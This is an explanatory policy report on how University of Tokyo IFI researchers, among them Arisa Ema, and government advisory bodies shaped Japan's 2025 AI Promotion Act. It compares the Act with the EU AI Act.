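# University of Tokyo IFI Researchers and Japan's AI Promotion Act

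## Japan's guideline-based AI policy and IFI's part in it, up to mid-2024

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law specifically on artificial intelligence. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The Act promotes the development and use of AI and creates a headquarters for AI policy inside the government. It sets no penalties and relies on guidelines to govern companies' conduct. In November 2026, the government outlined an amendment that would add duties and penalties for providers of advanced AI.

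Researchers at or linked to the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) advised on AI policy for years before ministers had a bill. The central figure is Arisa Ema, who worked on three sets of IFI recommendations in 2023 and sat on the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert advisory body on AI.

### The institute and Arisa Ema

The university founded IFI in April 2019 by merging a policy research institute with a centre for sustainability science. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *About IFI*, its job is to make policy recommendations and to bring academics together with government, industry and citizens. Its Technology Governance Policy Research Unit studies how society can steer scientific research and its applications. The unit houses the AI Governance Project, which the University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* page describes as a platform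 for discussion between sectors and countries. The project runs study groups on subjects such as medical AI and the risks of AI services. Companies with a stake in the rules took part in the research from the start, and the project's partners include the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu and the electronics company NEC.

The group's best-developed tool is the Risk Chain Model, a method for identifying what could go wrong with a particular AI application and arranging countermeasures against each scenario. Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor in the unit, cited the model when he opened a panel on AI safety in March 2024. He listed it among the unit's contributions to international debate, along with its work in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum (Institute for Future Initiatives, 2024).

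Ema's field is science and technology studies, and her doctoral thesis was on public attitudes to surveillance. According to her online CV, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, she was an assistant professor at IFI from April 2019 to March 2020 and an associate professor there from April 2021 to October 2023. In November 2023 she became an associate professor at Tokyo College, another University of Tokyo institute. She also joined the AI Strategy Council, which the government launched in May 2023, and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

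She remained connected with IFI after the move. IFI lists her as a member of its technology governance unit, under her Tokyo College title, and IFI and Tokyo College jointly ran a networking event on AI governance in March 2024, according to IFI's *A Networking Event to Share AI Governance Practices and Challenges Event Report* (2024). But she did her government work from November 2023 onwards as a Tokyo College academic.

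### Soft law and hard law

Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that a government or industry wants organisations to follow but that are not legally binding. Hard law means duties that the state can enforce. Most countries mix the two. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy across the Japanese government, compared three approaches in a slide. It described the European Union as having broad hard law with soft law filling in the detail, the United States as starting from soft law and adding hard law for particular purposes, and Japan as responding with soft law.

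Japan came to AI governance early. In April 2016 it proposed principles for AI development to a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, and its ministries then produced a run of non-binding documents. CSIS (2025) and Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University, writing in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, trace the main ones:

| Date | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) | Guidelines for AI research and development |
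| March 2019 | Cabinet Office | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI |
| 2019 | MIC | Guidelines for the use of AI |
| January 2022 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) | Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, version 1.1 |
| April 2024 | MIC and METI | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0 |

The Social Principles rest on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow from these values, according to the government action plan reproduced on Global NAPs' *Japan* page. Ema sat on the council that drew up the principles. In Ichikawa's view, METI's 2022 guidelines confirmed Japan's soft-law approach, in which the government publishes advice and businesses govern themselves.

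ChatGPT's release in late 2022 put that approach under pressure. The AI Strategy Council published a provisional list of issues in May 2023, and in June it told MIC and METI to merge their guidelines and update them for generative AI. Japan also held the G7 presidency at the time, and at the Hiroshima summit in May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process. By December, the process had produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

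The AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 combined the two efforts. They cover ten subjects, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and fair competition, with further items for developers, providers and users of AI. They also include guidance for companies working with the most advanced systems, which follows the Hiroshima texts. The ministries intend to keep revising the guidelines.

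The government's AI strategy team explained why Japan had no AI law in the Cabinet Office's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on the approach to AI rules. The team argued that Japan needs AI because its population is ageing and its workforce is shrinking, that legislation lags behind the technology, and that detailed rules of conduct can hold back innovation. It preferred to set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Ichikawa adds a cultural explanation, that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about a future AI threatening humanity, so hardly anyone in Japan calls for strict precautionary rules.

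Some hard law did apply to AI. Medical devices containing AI needed approval, self-driving cars had to meet safety standards, and the criminal code and privacy law covered AI like anything else. But Japan had no binding rule aimed specifically at large or high-risk AI systems.

Ichikawa thinks guidelines can work in Japan because most businesses accept and follow them, but acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors ignore them.

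### What IFI recommended in 2023

IFI published its Policy Recommendation No. 21, *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination*, in March 2023, two months before the Hiroshima summit. Ema was its rapporteur and editor. Its commenters included Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo engineer who chairs the AI Strategy Council.

The paper recommended that the G7 accept two foundations: that the development and use of AI should comply with human rights and democratic values, and that anyone putting AI principles into practice should respect the institutions and culture of the place and field concerned. It also proposed that G7 members jointly develop international standards for managing risk, research how people and AI work together, teach people to use and govern AI, and support forums where governments, companies and citizens can respond quickly to new developments.

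The proposal on standards is the most concrete. It is difficult to guarantee in advance how an AI system will perform or to verify afterwards why it failed, so the researchers wanted organisations to share good practice and accident reports. Certification would give them an incentive, supported by a system for investigating accidents.

No. 21 says little about binding law. A footnote lists the EU's proposed regulation and bills in the United States and Canada, and the text presents such measures alongside voluntary tools without urging anyone to copy them. An addendum on generative AI warns that overly restrictive rules, imposed while a technology is emerging, could shut out smaller companies, leave the market to a few large ones and hinder the free use of public-domain information. This warning concerns strict rules made early and does not exclude a later or lighter law.

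Six months later, the Institute for Future Initiatives published No. 23, *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023). Ema drafted it for the Hiroshima AI Process in discussion with three outside experts, Toshiya Jitsuzumi, Hiroshi Nakagawa and Naonori Kato. The paper proposed setting up standing forums for debate, promoting "interoperability" between national frameworks, and spelling out who is responsible for what along the chain from developer to user.

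Interoperability here means that countries keep their own kinds of rules while working towards shared goals. It is less demanding than mutual recognition, under which governments coordinate their domestic procedures. It appeals to Japan because a country with guidelines could cooperate on equal terms with one that has statutes.

This second paper also discusses when a new law would be justified. Where AI only makes an existing process more efficient, the drafters thought regulators could usually reinterpret or extend existing rules. They saw a stronger case for new measures, including legislation, where it is unclear whether existing law covers a service, where a system has new features and acts without human intervention, or where vulnerable people need protection. Even then, they wanted open discussion first and regular review afterwards.

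Legislation can help innovation where existing law is unclear, contrary to the usual argument that it hinders innovation. For example, a company offering an AI health service may hold back because it cannot tell how the Medical Practitioners Act applies, and legislation could settle the matter.

The drafters looked to contracts between firms to settle responsibility, with public bodies monitoring the market because start-up developers often have to bargain with large corporations. For harm to consumers, they considered insurance, public committees to investigate accidents, and a fund for victims of AI services that bring large benefits but will predictably injure some people.

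They also sorted rules by who makes them and whether the state enforces them. Industry standards can become compulsory when a statute backs them, and markets and reputation can discipline companies without state involvement. According to a footnote to the table, even unenforceable guidelines strongly influence businesses in Japan. Ichikawa makes the same point, and much of the case for soft law depends on it, but neither source offers data on compliance.

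In 2023 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, was drafting a convention on AI. Japan was the only Asian observer at the talks. In October, IFI issued *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023) as No. 25, which examined what joining would require of Japan. The convention would legally bind countries that joined but leave each largely free to choose how to meet its obligations.

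Ema and colleagues first recommended that Japan identify which of its rules the treaty would affect and negotiate accordingly. The draft allowed exceptions to its principles, for example for public safety or crime prevention, only where domestic law or international obligations "already" permitted them. Japan had few laws on AI and many guidelines. If guidelines did not count as domestic law, Japan might have to legislate before it could rely on an exception. They advised the government to find out whether guidelines counted, to seek a looser phrase if they did not, and if necessary to press to have "already" removed.

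Second, they wanted Japan to develop a workable method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, compatible with both the convention and the business guidelines then in preparation. Third, they urged the government to start planning an oversight mechanism at once. The draft convention required each party to have an independent and impartial mechanism, with adequate powers and resources, to supervise compliance. Japan could create a new commission or designate an existing agency, but it could not join without such a mechanism.

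No. 25 shows the limits of guidelines more clearly than the two earlier papers. It defends them, even suggesting that Japan change the convention's language to fit them, but accepts that an international commitment could oblige the country to build supervisory bodies and perhaps pass laws. The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024. Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

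### The turn towards legislation in 2024

Lawyers working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) made the first detailed proposal for hard law. In February 2024, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) outlined a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". It was the private proposal of volunteers from a working group of the party's AI project team. One of them, Atsushi Okada, also sat on the AI Strategy Council and had commented on IFI's No. 23.

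The draft dealt with frontier models, the most powerful general systems. The government would designate developers whose models passed some threshold of size and purpose, which the drafters left open. Designated developers would have seven duties:

- test the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both internally and with outsiders;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
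- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- have third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- promote research on AI's risks to society.

The list closely follows the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023, but the draft added enforcement. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the new AI Safety Institute, the government could inspect them and demand corrections, and violations could bring fines or criminal penalties. Industry would write the detailed standards. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) calls this co-regulation, in which the state decides what companies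 must do and the private sector works out how. The law firm's institute adds that the drafters did not intend to cover small models or start-ups.

Ichikawa interprets the proposal mainly as an attempt to avoid criticism that Japan's laws are inadequate. The drafters had more practical reasons, based on two scenarios. In one, a serious incident involves an American model, and the developer responds first to regulators that can compel it to, so the Japanese government learns the facts late. In the other, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima framework offers its model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. Guidelines help little in either case, because the government has no power to demand information.

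By April the LDP had adopted part of the idea. Its annual AI white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), called for an approach based on voluntary action, with soft law and the minimum necessary hard law.

The government's strategy team brought its paper on AI rules to the AI Strategy Council on 22 May 2024. The team kept soft law as the default and recommended no regulation for low-risk developers. For developers of large, high-impact models, it proposed examining whether Japan needed a statute to supplement the guidelines, perhaps one that set basic duties and left the details to the AI Safety Institute and industry. For those who use AI, the team's test was whether AI replaced human judgement. Some employers already screened video interviews with AI, but a person checked every rejection, so the team saw no need yet to change the law.

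The team also listed the drawbacks of hard law: compliance costs, a chilling effect on business, and the difficulty of enforcing rules against foreign developers online. The council's members supported the paper. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), record one member saying that businesses should not have to operate in a legal grey area, an argument for legislation that had appeared in No. 23. Another observed that joining the Council of Europe convention would require new arrangements at home, a warning given earlier in No. 25. Ema was present, but the minutes do not attribute comments to individuals.

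On 19 July 2024 the council, with Ema taking part as a member, approved an AI institutional study group to consider legislation (Cabinet Office, *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2024). The group's members included Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, two of the people behind the February draft, and Yuko Harayama, a co-author of No. 25. The group first met on 2 August, jointly with the council.

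## The 2024 study group and the drafting of the bill

The study group had to examine what rules Japan should have for AI, including whether it needed a new law. The group worked under the AI Strategy Council, which reported to a council of all cabinet ministers. Under its founding document, the AI Strategy Council's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), the group normally met in private. The chair published summaries of the discussions but could withhold all or part of them.

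Kishida gave the group four principles on 2 August 2024: Japan should balance its response to risk with innovation, keep its rules flexible, make them compatible with other countries' rules, and ensure that the government buys and uses AI properly.

The group met seven times and heard 15 witnesses, according to the AI Strategy Council and study group's interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025).

| Date | Meeting | Business |
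|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 | 1st, joint with the council | Current policy and open questions |
| 23 August | 2nd | Hearings: University of Tokyo law professor Joji Shishido, the education company Benesse, the city of Kobe, a network of AI research bodies, a lawyer |
| 10 September | 3rd | Hearings: AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, the delivery company Yamato Transport, Japan's committee on international AI standards |
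| 12 September | 4th | Hearings: Google, Microsoft, Meta, the telecoms company NTT, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, Osamu Sudo of Chuo University |
| 26 December | 5th | Draft interim report |
| 26 December | 6th, joint with the council | Draft interim report |
| 4 February 2025 | 7th, joint with the council | Draft as revised after public consultation |

None of the witnesses was an organisation of authors, artists or performers, whose work developers use to train generative AI. Other parts of the government were handling copyright, but respondents to the public consultation complained about the omission.

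### Members and University of Tokyo links

Five of the 14 members came from companies or industry bodies, and one came from an association of consumer advisers. The rest were mainly academics and lawyers, but also included Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute.

Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired both the study group and the council, is an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo but is not at IFI. Ema was not a member of the study group, but she attended all three joint meetings as a council member, listed under Tokyo College. She also sat in on the hearing of 10 September, according to the study group's minutes of that day (2024).

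The group's roster, *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, lists nobody under IFI. It lists Fumiko Kudo under Osaka University and Yuri Nakao under Fujitsu, though such rosters may omit visiting posts. The clearest link to IFI's earlier work was Yuko Harayama, who had co-written the institute's paper on the Council of Europe convention.

### How far to legislate

The published minutes name the chair and the ministers when they speak, but not the other members, so readers cannot tell what Ema said about light legislation or whether she spoke on it. The minutes do show the range of opinion in the group.

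Several members wanted restraint in regulating AI. At the first meeting, one proposed that the government monitor AI developers, who would report on their risk management regularly and after any serious incident. Under this proposal, companies that provide or use AI would stay under existing laws and guidelines. Another member feared that rules stricter than those in the United States would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan, and suggested a clause requiring periodic review or a law that expires after a set time. The minutes of the joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), record both proposals.

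Even supporters of restraint saw a problem with guidelines. One member recalled explaining the AI Guidelines for Business to foreign companies, which turned to other subjects once they heard there was no penalty. The member said that major companies complied anyway, but that Japan should consider using legal force to obtain information. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a weakness in the case for soft law. IFI's No. 23 and Ichikawa had both relied on the willingness of businesses in Japan to follow guidelines, which is weak evidence of how companies based elsewhere would behave.

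The disagreement with existing policy was sharper on recruitment. In May, the government's strategy team saw no need to change the law on AI screening of job applicants, because a person checked every rejection. In August, a study group member replied that such systems need their own rules because they can be inaccurate and opaque in ways that privacy law does not address. In December, a member asked ministries to check whether employers were obeying the law and to enforce it. The member also doubted that Japanese recruiters followed an OECD principle, which Japan helped write, that people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it.

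Officials were preparing a bill by November. That month the Cabinet Office wrote *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024), a briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The bill's provisional title already referred to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The planned contents were general provisions, basic measures, a national strategy and a headquarters to carry it out, with no chapter on penalties.

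The hearings had ended in September, so the officials could draw on them. But the outline of a promotional law existed before the study group formally considered its draft report on 26 December.

The joint meeting that day lasted half an hour. One member called the draft the best available policy and thought it could offer the world a Japanese alternative to the EU's comprehensive regulation. Another, concerned about consumers, wanted strict legal rules against AI-enabled fraud. A third thought the contrast between European hard law and American soft law was outdated, and asked what values a Japanese law would protect. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida, then told ministers to prepare a bill for early submission, according to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Matsuo closed the meeting by saying the study group had moved beyond a simple choice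 between hard and soft law, since the government would gain some power to investigate while much else stayed voluntary.

### The interim report's argument

The argument for a law started from Japan's low use of generative AI. According to government figures in the interim report, 9.1% of individuals in Japan used it, compared with 56.3% in China, 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies surveyed, 46.8% in Japan used it at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States. The council and study group warned that Japan would lose competitiveness if use stayed low.

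The two bodies connected low use of AI with public unease. In a 17-country survey by the consultancy KPMG, 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. Some 77% thought AI needed regulation, about average. The two bodies concluded that Japan had to make AI more transparent and trustworthy to spread its use.

There is little evidence that a lack of rules was the main reason for low use of generative AI. Another survey asked 620 people who were unwilling to use it or undecided what would change their minds. The most popular answers, which included proper monitoring and privacy rules, were each chosen by only about 22%. Better rules might still reassure some people.

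The next step was to rely on existing law. Japan had already seen criminal cases over face-swapped pornography, a computer virus made with generative AI, and a fraud that used an AI-generated woman. A table in the report matches each type of risk with the statutes that might apply, from product liability to election law. In the final version, the only risk with no statute listed is that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do many kinds of task as well as a human. The listed statutes touch on the risks but may not give victims a practical remedy.

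The two bodies then weighed the options for new rules. Penalties make rules easier to enforce, but legislators need time to define what the law prohibits, and Japanese companies may be so careful to comply that they abandon new products. Guidelines can change quickly but depend on voluntary cooperation. A middle option was a law that states companies' responsibilities without punishing violations. The two bodies expected such a law to have some effect on conduct. They recommended regulating only where voluntary efforts were unlikely to work.

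JEITA, the electronics industry association, found a flaw in this reasoning. Foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies are a poor basis for policy. The two bodies acknowledged this dependence. They wanted the law to cover foreign companies and suggested approaching them through their Japanese branches or representatives. That would help officials contact the companies, but it would give unwilling ones little reason to cooperate.

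Two parts of the plan needed a statute. One was a stronger central body, with a national strategy and clear authority to ask ministries for help. AI policy cut across ministries, and the time between research and use had become too short for each ministry to act separately. Ishiba had already announced that all cabinet ministers would sit on this body.

The other was a legal basis for requesting information from companies in Japan and abroad. The government would issue guidance based on the Hiroshima AI Process, survey how companies developed and used AI, and investigate serious violations of people's rights. It could then advise those involved and publish what it learned. The two bodies wanted the requests grounded in law because none of this would work without companies' cooperation. They proposed no penalty for refusing a request, and they wanted safeguards against arbitrary use of the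 power, including due process and respect for privacy.

This was much weaker than the LDP lawyers' draft of February 2024, although Tonomura and Ikegai worked on both. The interim report does not propose special duties for designated developers of frontier models. It also questions thresholds based on the computing power used in training, because some smaller models now perform well, but does not settle on a replacement for those thresholds. It does keep the drafters' concern that the government might not learn the facts about a foreign model in time.

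Some recommendations resemble those in IFI's 2023 papers, including those for certification that rewards careful companies, investigation of serious accidents, and interoperability between countries' rules. However, the G7 and international standards bodies were discussing similar ideas, so the resemblance does not establish that IFI was the source.

Government purchasing was another way to influence companies without regulating them. Kudo gave the fifth meeting a paper on the subject, published by the Cabinet Office. According to the paper, public procurement accounts for about 10–15% of GDP in OECD countries. The two bodies recommended guidelines for buying AI, partly to give companies hoping to sell to the government a reason to improve safety.

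### The public consultation

The government took comments on the draft interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 4,557, according to the secretariat's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations.

Individuals submitted 975 comments on the choice between law and soft law, more than on any other topic. Many considered existing laws and guidelines inadequate and wanted penalties. They also asked for a duty to disclose training data, mandatory watermarks to counter deepfakes, and a place for rights holders in the discussions. One disputed the premise, suggesting that few Japanese people used AI because they were well informed enough to know it was unreliable.

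Organisations disagreed among themselves. Amazon wanted the government to request only information closely related to a specific risk, and urged caution about demanding training data. NTT Data, an IT services company, thought the law should provide for information requests only where a serious violation of rights had occurred or was likely. SoftBank wanted consistent rules for domestic and foreign firms, warning that some foreign companies might weigh the penalties against the profits and choose to operate in grey areas. The newspaper publishers' association called for a duty to disclose training data, and the Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content.

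These comments do not measure public opinion, because the people who wrote them chose to take part and often sent more than one. Their support for regulation is consistent with the KPMG survey that the council and study group had used. The survey result concerned regulation in general, so it supports the decision to legislate but does not settle whether the law should punish companies.

Most comments received a standard reply that the government would note them or that they might inform future policy. In response to calls for penalties, the secretariat added the criminal cases, to show that existing law already covered misuse, and examples of what the planned guidance might contain. These examples included steps to reduce inappropriate outputs and support for "appropriate transparency" of training data. The report thus offered a possible guideline item to people who had asked for a binding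 duty. On labels for AI-generated content, the revised report notes that some countries require them and advises Japan to watch developments.

A smaller change to the draft table shows the limits of relying on existing law. The table had listed no statute for harmful relationships between people and AI, such as a case in which someone absorbed in conversations with a chatbot dies by suicide. JEITA proposed that any new law concentrate on this risk and on loss of control, the two risks for which the table listed no statute. An individual suggested adding the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, and the secretariat did, which filled the gap in the table without giving anyone new protection.

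The secretariat told the joint meeting of 4 February that the revisions had not changed the report's substance. Members again differed in emphasis. One argued that the state's duty to protect lives, property and rights could outweigh short-term innovation. Another welcomed the report on behalf of business. A third wanted independent audits of the new central body where trade secrets or national security prevented it from publishing its reasoning. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), nobody objected when Matsuo asked members to approve the text.

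Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, said he aimed to introduce a bill during the current Diet session. The government submitted it on 28 February 2025.

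## The Act passed in May 2025, compared with the EU AI Act

The bill took three months to pass. The upper house of the Diet gave final approval on 28 May 2025, with support from the governing LDP and Komeito and three opposition parties, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

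A committee in each house attached a supplementary resolution to the bill, a list of requests with political weight but no legal force. The lower house committee's resolution of April has 15 items and the upper house committee's of 27 May has 20, and they overlap heavily. Both committees asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid overburdening companies when it investigates or advises them. But they also asked it to work out effective measures for companies that ignore its guidance. The lower house committee limited this request to matters that could pose serious risks, and the upper house committee extended it to foreign companies.

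Before the Act passed, both committees wanted the government to consider regulation, with stricter rules for greater risks, if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. So legislators already foresaw that voluntary cooperation might fail.

### The 28 articles

The Act is what Japanese lawyers call a basic law, which sets national policy and leaves most of the work to the government. Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles in four chapters, plus supplementary provisions.

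In a Cabinet Office briefing in January 2025, officials explained why they wanted a separate statute. Japan's basic law on science covered only research, its basic law on the digital society covered only the use of information, and neither dealt with national security. The officials drew on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which covers everything from research to practical use.

Articles 1 to 3 state the Act's purpose, define "AI-related technology" and set the principles. The purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. "AI-related technology" means technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and the information systems that use it. The officials' examples include chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

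Under the principles, Japan should keep its own capacity to develop AI, coordinate policy from basic research to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. The principles also call for transparency, because improper development or use of AI could help criminals, leak personal data or infringe copyright. The officials gave the examples of a developer that knowingly leaves pirate sites in its training data and an employee who types customers' details into a service without knowing who will receive them.

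Articles 4 to 10 mainly assign responsibilities. The national government must make and carry out AI policy and promote the use of AI in its own work, and local governments must adopt measures suited to their areas. Universities and other research bodies should try to develop AI, train specialists and cooperate with policy. Citizens should try to learn about AI and cooperate too.

Article 7 covers businesses, meaning anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business. The developer of a frontier model therefore has the same duties as a shop with a chatbot. Businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. Research bodies and citizens only have to try to cooperate.

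Commentators disagree about how strongly Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes cooperation as a duty of effort, meaning that businesses only have to try. FPF worked from a machine translation, and the Act's text does not support its reading. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI laws by the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, notes that the duty is stronger than a duty of effort, but that breaking it carries no penalty.

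Articles 11 to 17 require the government to support research, promote shared use of computing facilities and data, train specialists, educate the public and help write international norms. Articles 13 and 16 matter most for regulation. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in keeping with international norms, such as those of the Hiroshima AI Process. Article 16 requires it to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights, and consider responses. It must then use this work to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures".

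Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts and the cabinet approves. The Act sets no deadline for the plan and no interval for updating it. Articles 19 to 28 create the headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations, which gives it the authority across ministries that the interim report had recommended. It can also ask private companies for help when it finds this "particularly necessary".

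A review clause requires the government to examine how the Act is working, taking account of international trends and social change, and to act on the results if necessary. The clause sets no date for the review.

### If a company refuses to cooperate

Suppose the government looks into a voice-cloning service that fraudsters use, and the company ignores its questions. The company would breach Article 7, but the Act would not let officials fine it, search its offices, force it to hand over documents or make it withdraw the service. They could keep asking, give advice, look for information elsewhere and warn the public. The police and the privacy regulator could still use their powers under other laws.

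It is less clear whether officials could publish the company's name. In January 2025, the government planned for the bill to allow this in malicious cases, but not to include penalties or improvement orders, according to Jiji Press's *悪質事業者名を公表* (2025). When the bill passed, The Japan News reported that the government had this power, while Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) mentioned only advice to businesses and warnings to the public.

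The Act does not mention publicly naming companies, so the government would have to rely on Article 16, which lets it inform businesses and "other people" and take other necessary measures. A public warning that identifies a dangerous service fits those words fairly well. Naming a company just to punish it for not answering questions would be harder to justify, since the Act provides no punishment for refusal. The Act also gives companies no procedure for responding before officials name them, despite the interim report's call for safeguards.

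FPF thinks the threat of bad publicity could be a powerful deterrent in Japan. This is plausible for a well-known company that sells to the Japanese public, but an obscure foreign developer has little reputation in Japan to lose.

The Act has no clause on foreign companies. According to One Asia Lawyers, the minister responsible told the lower house in April 2025 that the Act covers those that do business with people or companies in Japan, for example by using Japanese. But the government has no more power to compel these companies than domestic ones.

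### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU AI Act works mainly as a product safety law. It sets duties that companies must meet before they sell or use certain kinds of AI, whereas Japan's Act relies on guidelines and on investigation after harm occurs. The EU law also excludes AI for military and national security purposes, while the Japanese Act treats national security as a reason to promote AI.

The EU law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and transparency requirements for some others, such as chatbots. Most remaining systems are subject to no specific requirements. The law also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Japan's Act has neither risk tiers nor special rules for such models.

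In 2026, the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but also banned AI that removes clothes from images of people ("nudification") and systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| EU rules | When they apply | Maximum fine |
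|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025; the new bans from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; existing generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks | €15 million or 3% |
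| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also has duties for high-impact AI, but its maximum fine is much lower than the EU's. FPF puts it at 30 million won, about $21,000.

The EU's rules on general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation was used to train them. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as helping people make chemical weapons or escaping human control.

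The Commission can also designate a smaller model after considering its size, training data, test results and number of users, according to Tokyo College's report on a July 2025 webinar. This discretion partly addresses the interim report's objection to thresholds based on computing power, but makes the rules less predictable for developers.

### Two cases under both laws

If a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it in both Japan and the EU, EU law requires it to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the model has passed the threshold above which the law presumes systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. If it has no base in the EU, it must appoint a representative there.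 Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

In Japan, a company's obligations do not depend on the size of its model. The Act does not require the company to notify anyone, test the model or report an accident. The company must cooperate if the government investigates, but there is no penalty for refusing, though it might harm the company's reputation.

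Under the Act, Japan could therefore still learn the facts of an accident late, as the LDP lawyers feared. Japan may still benefit from EU safety duties if the company sells the same model everywhere, but its reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the Japanese government.

A Tokyo retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants has the same two duties under Article 7 as the developer of the large model. The Act does not require it to tell applicants about the AI, check the rankings for bias or let applicants challenge a rejection. Employment and privacy law still apply. If the system violated applicants' rights, the government could analyse the case and advise the retailer.

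The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The supplier of an AI system that screens applicants will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and tell applicants about it.

But these duties do not start until 2 December 2027. Until then, the EU AI Act places few duties specific to screening applicants on a retailer in Paris, although it already bans most AI that infers emotions in the workplace. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions. For now, the two AI laws therefore differ much less on recruitment than on very large models.

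### The webinars on the "Brussels Effect"

The Tokyo retailer would also fall under the EU law if it used the system to choose staff for a branch in Paris. IFI and Tokyo College ran five webinars for Japanese companies on such questions between 11 December 2024 and 28 July 2025, with Ema as moderator. The series followed the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties. The first webinar drew 583 people, according to Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect*.

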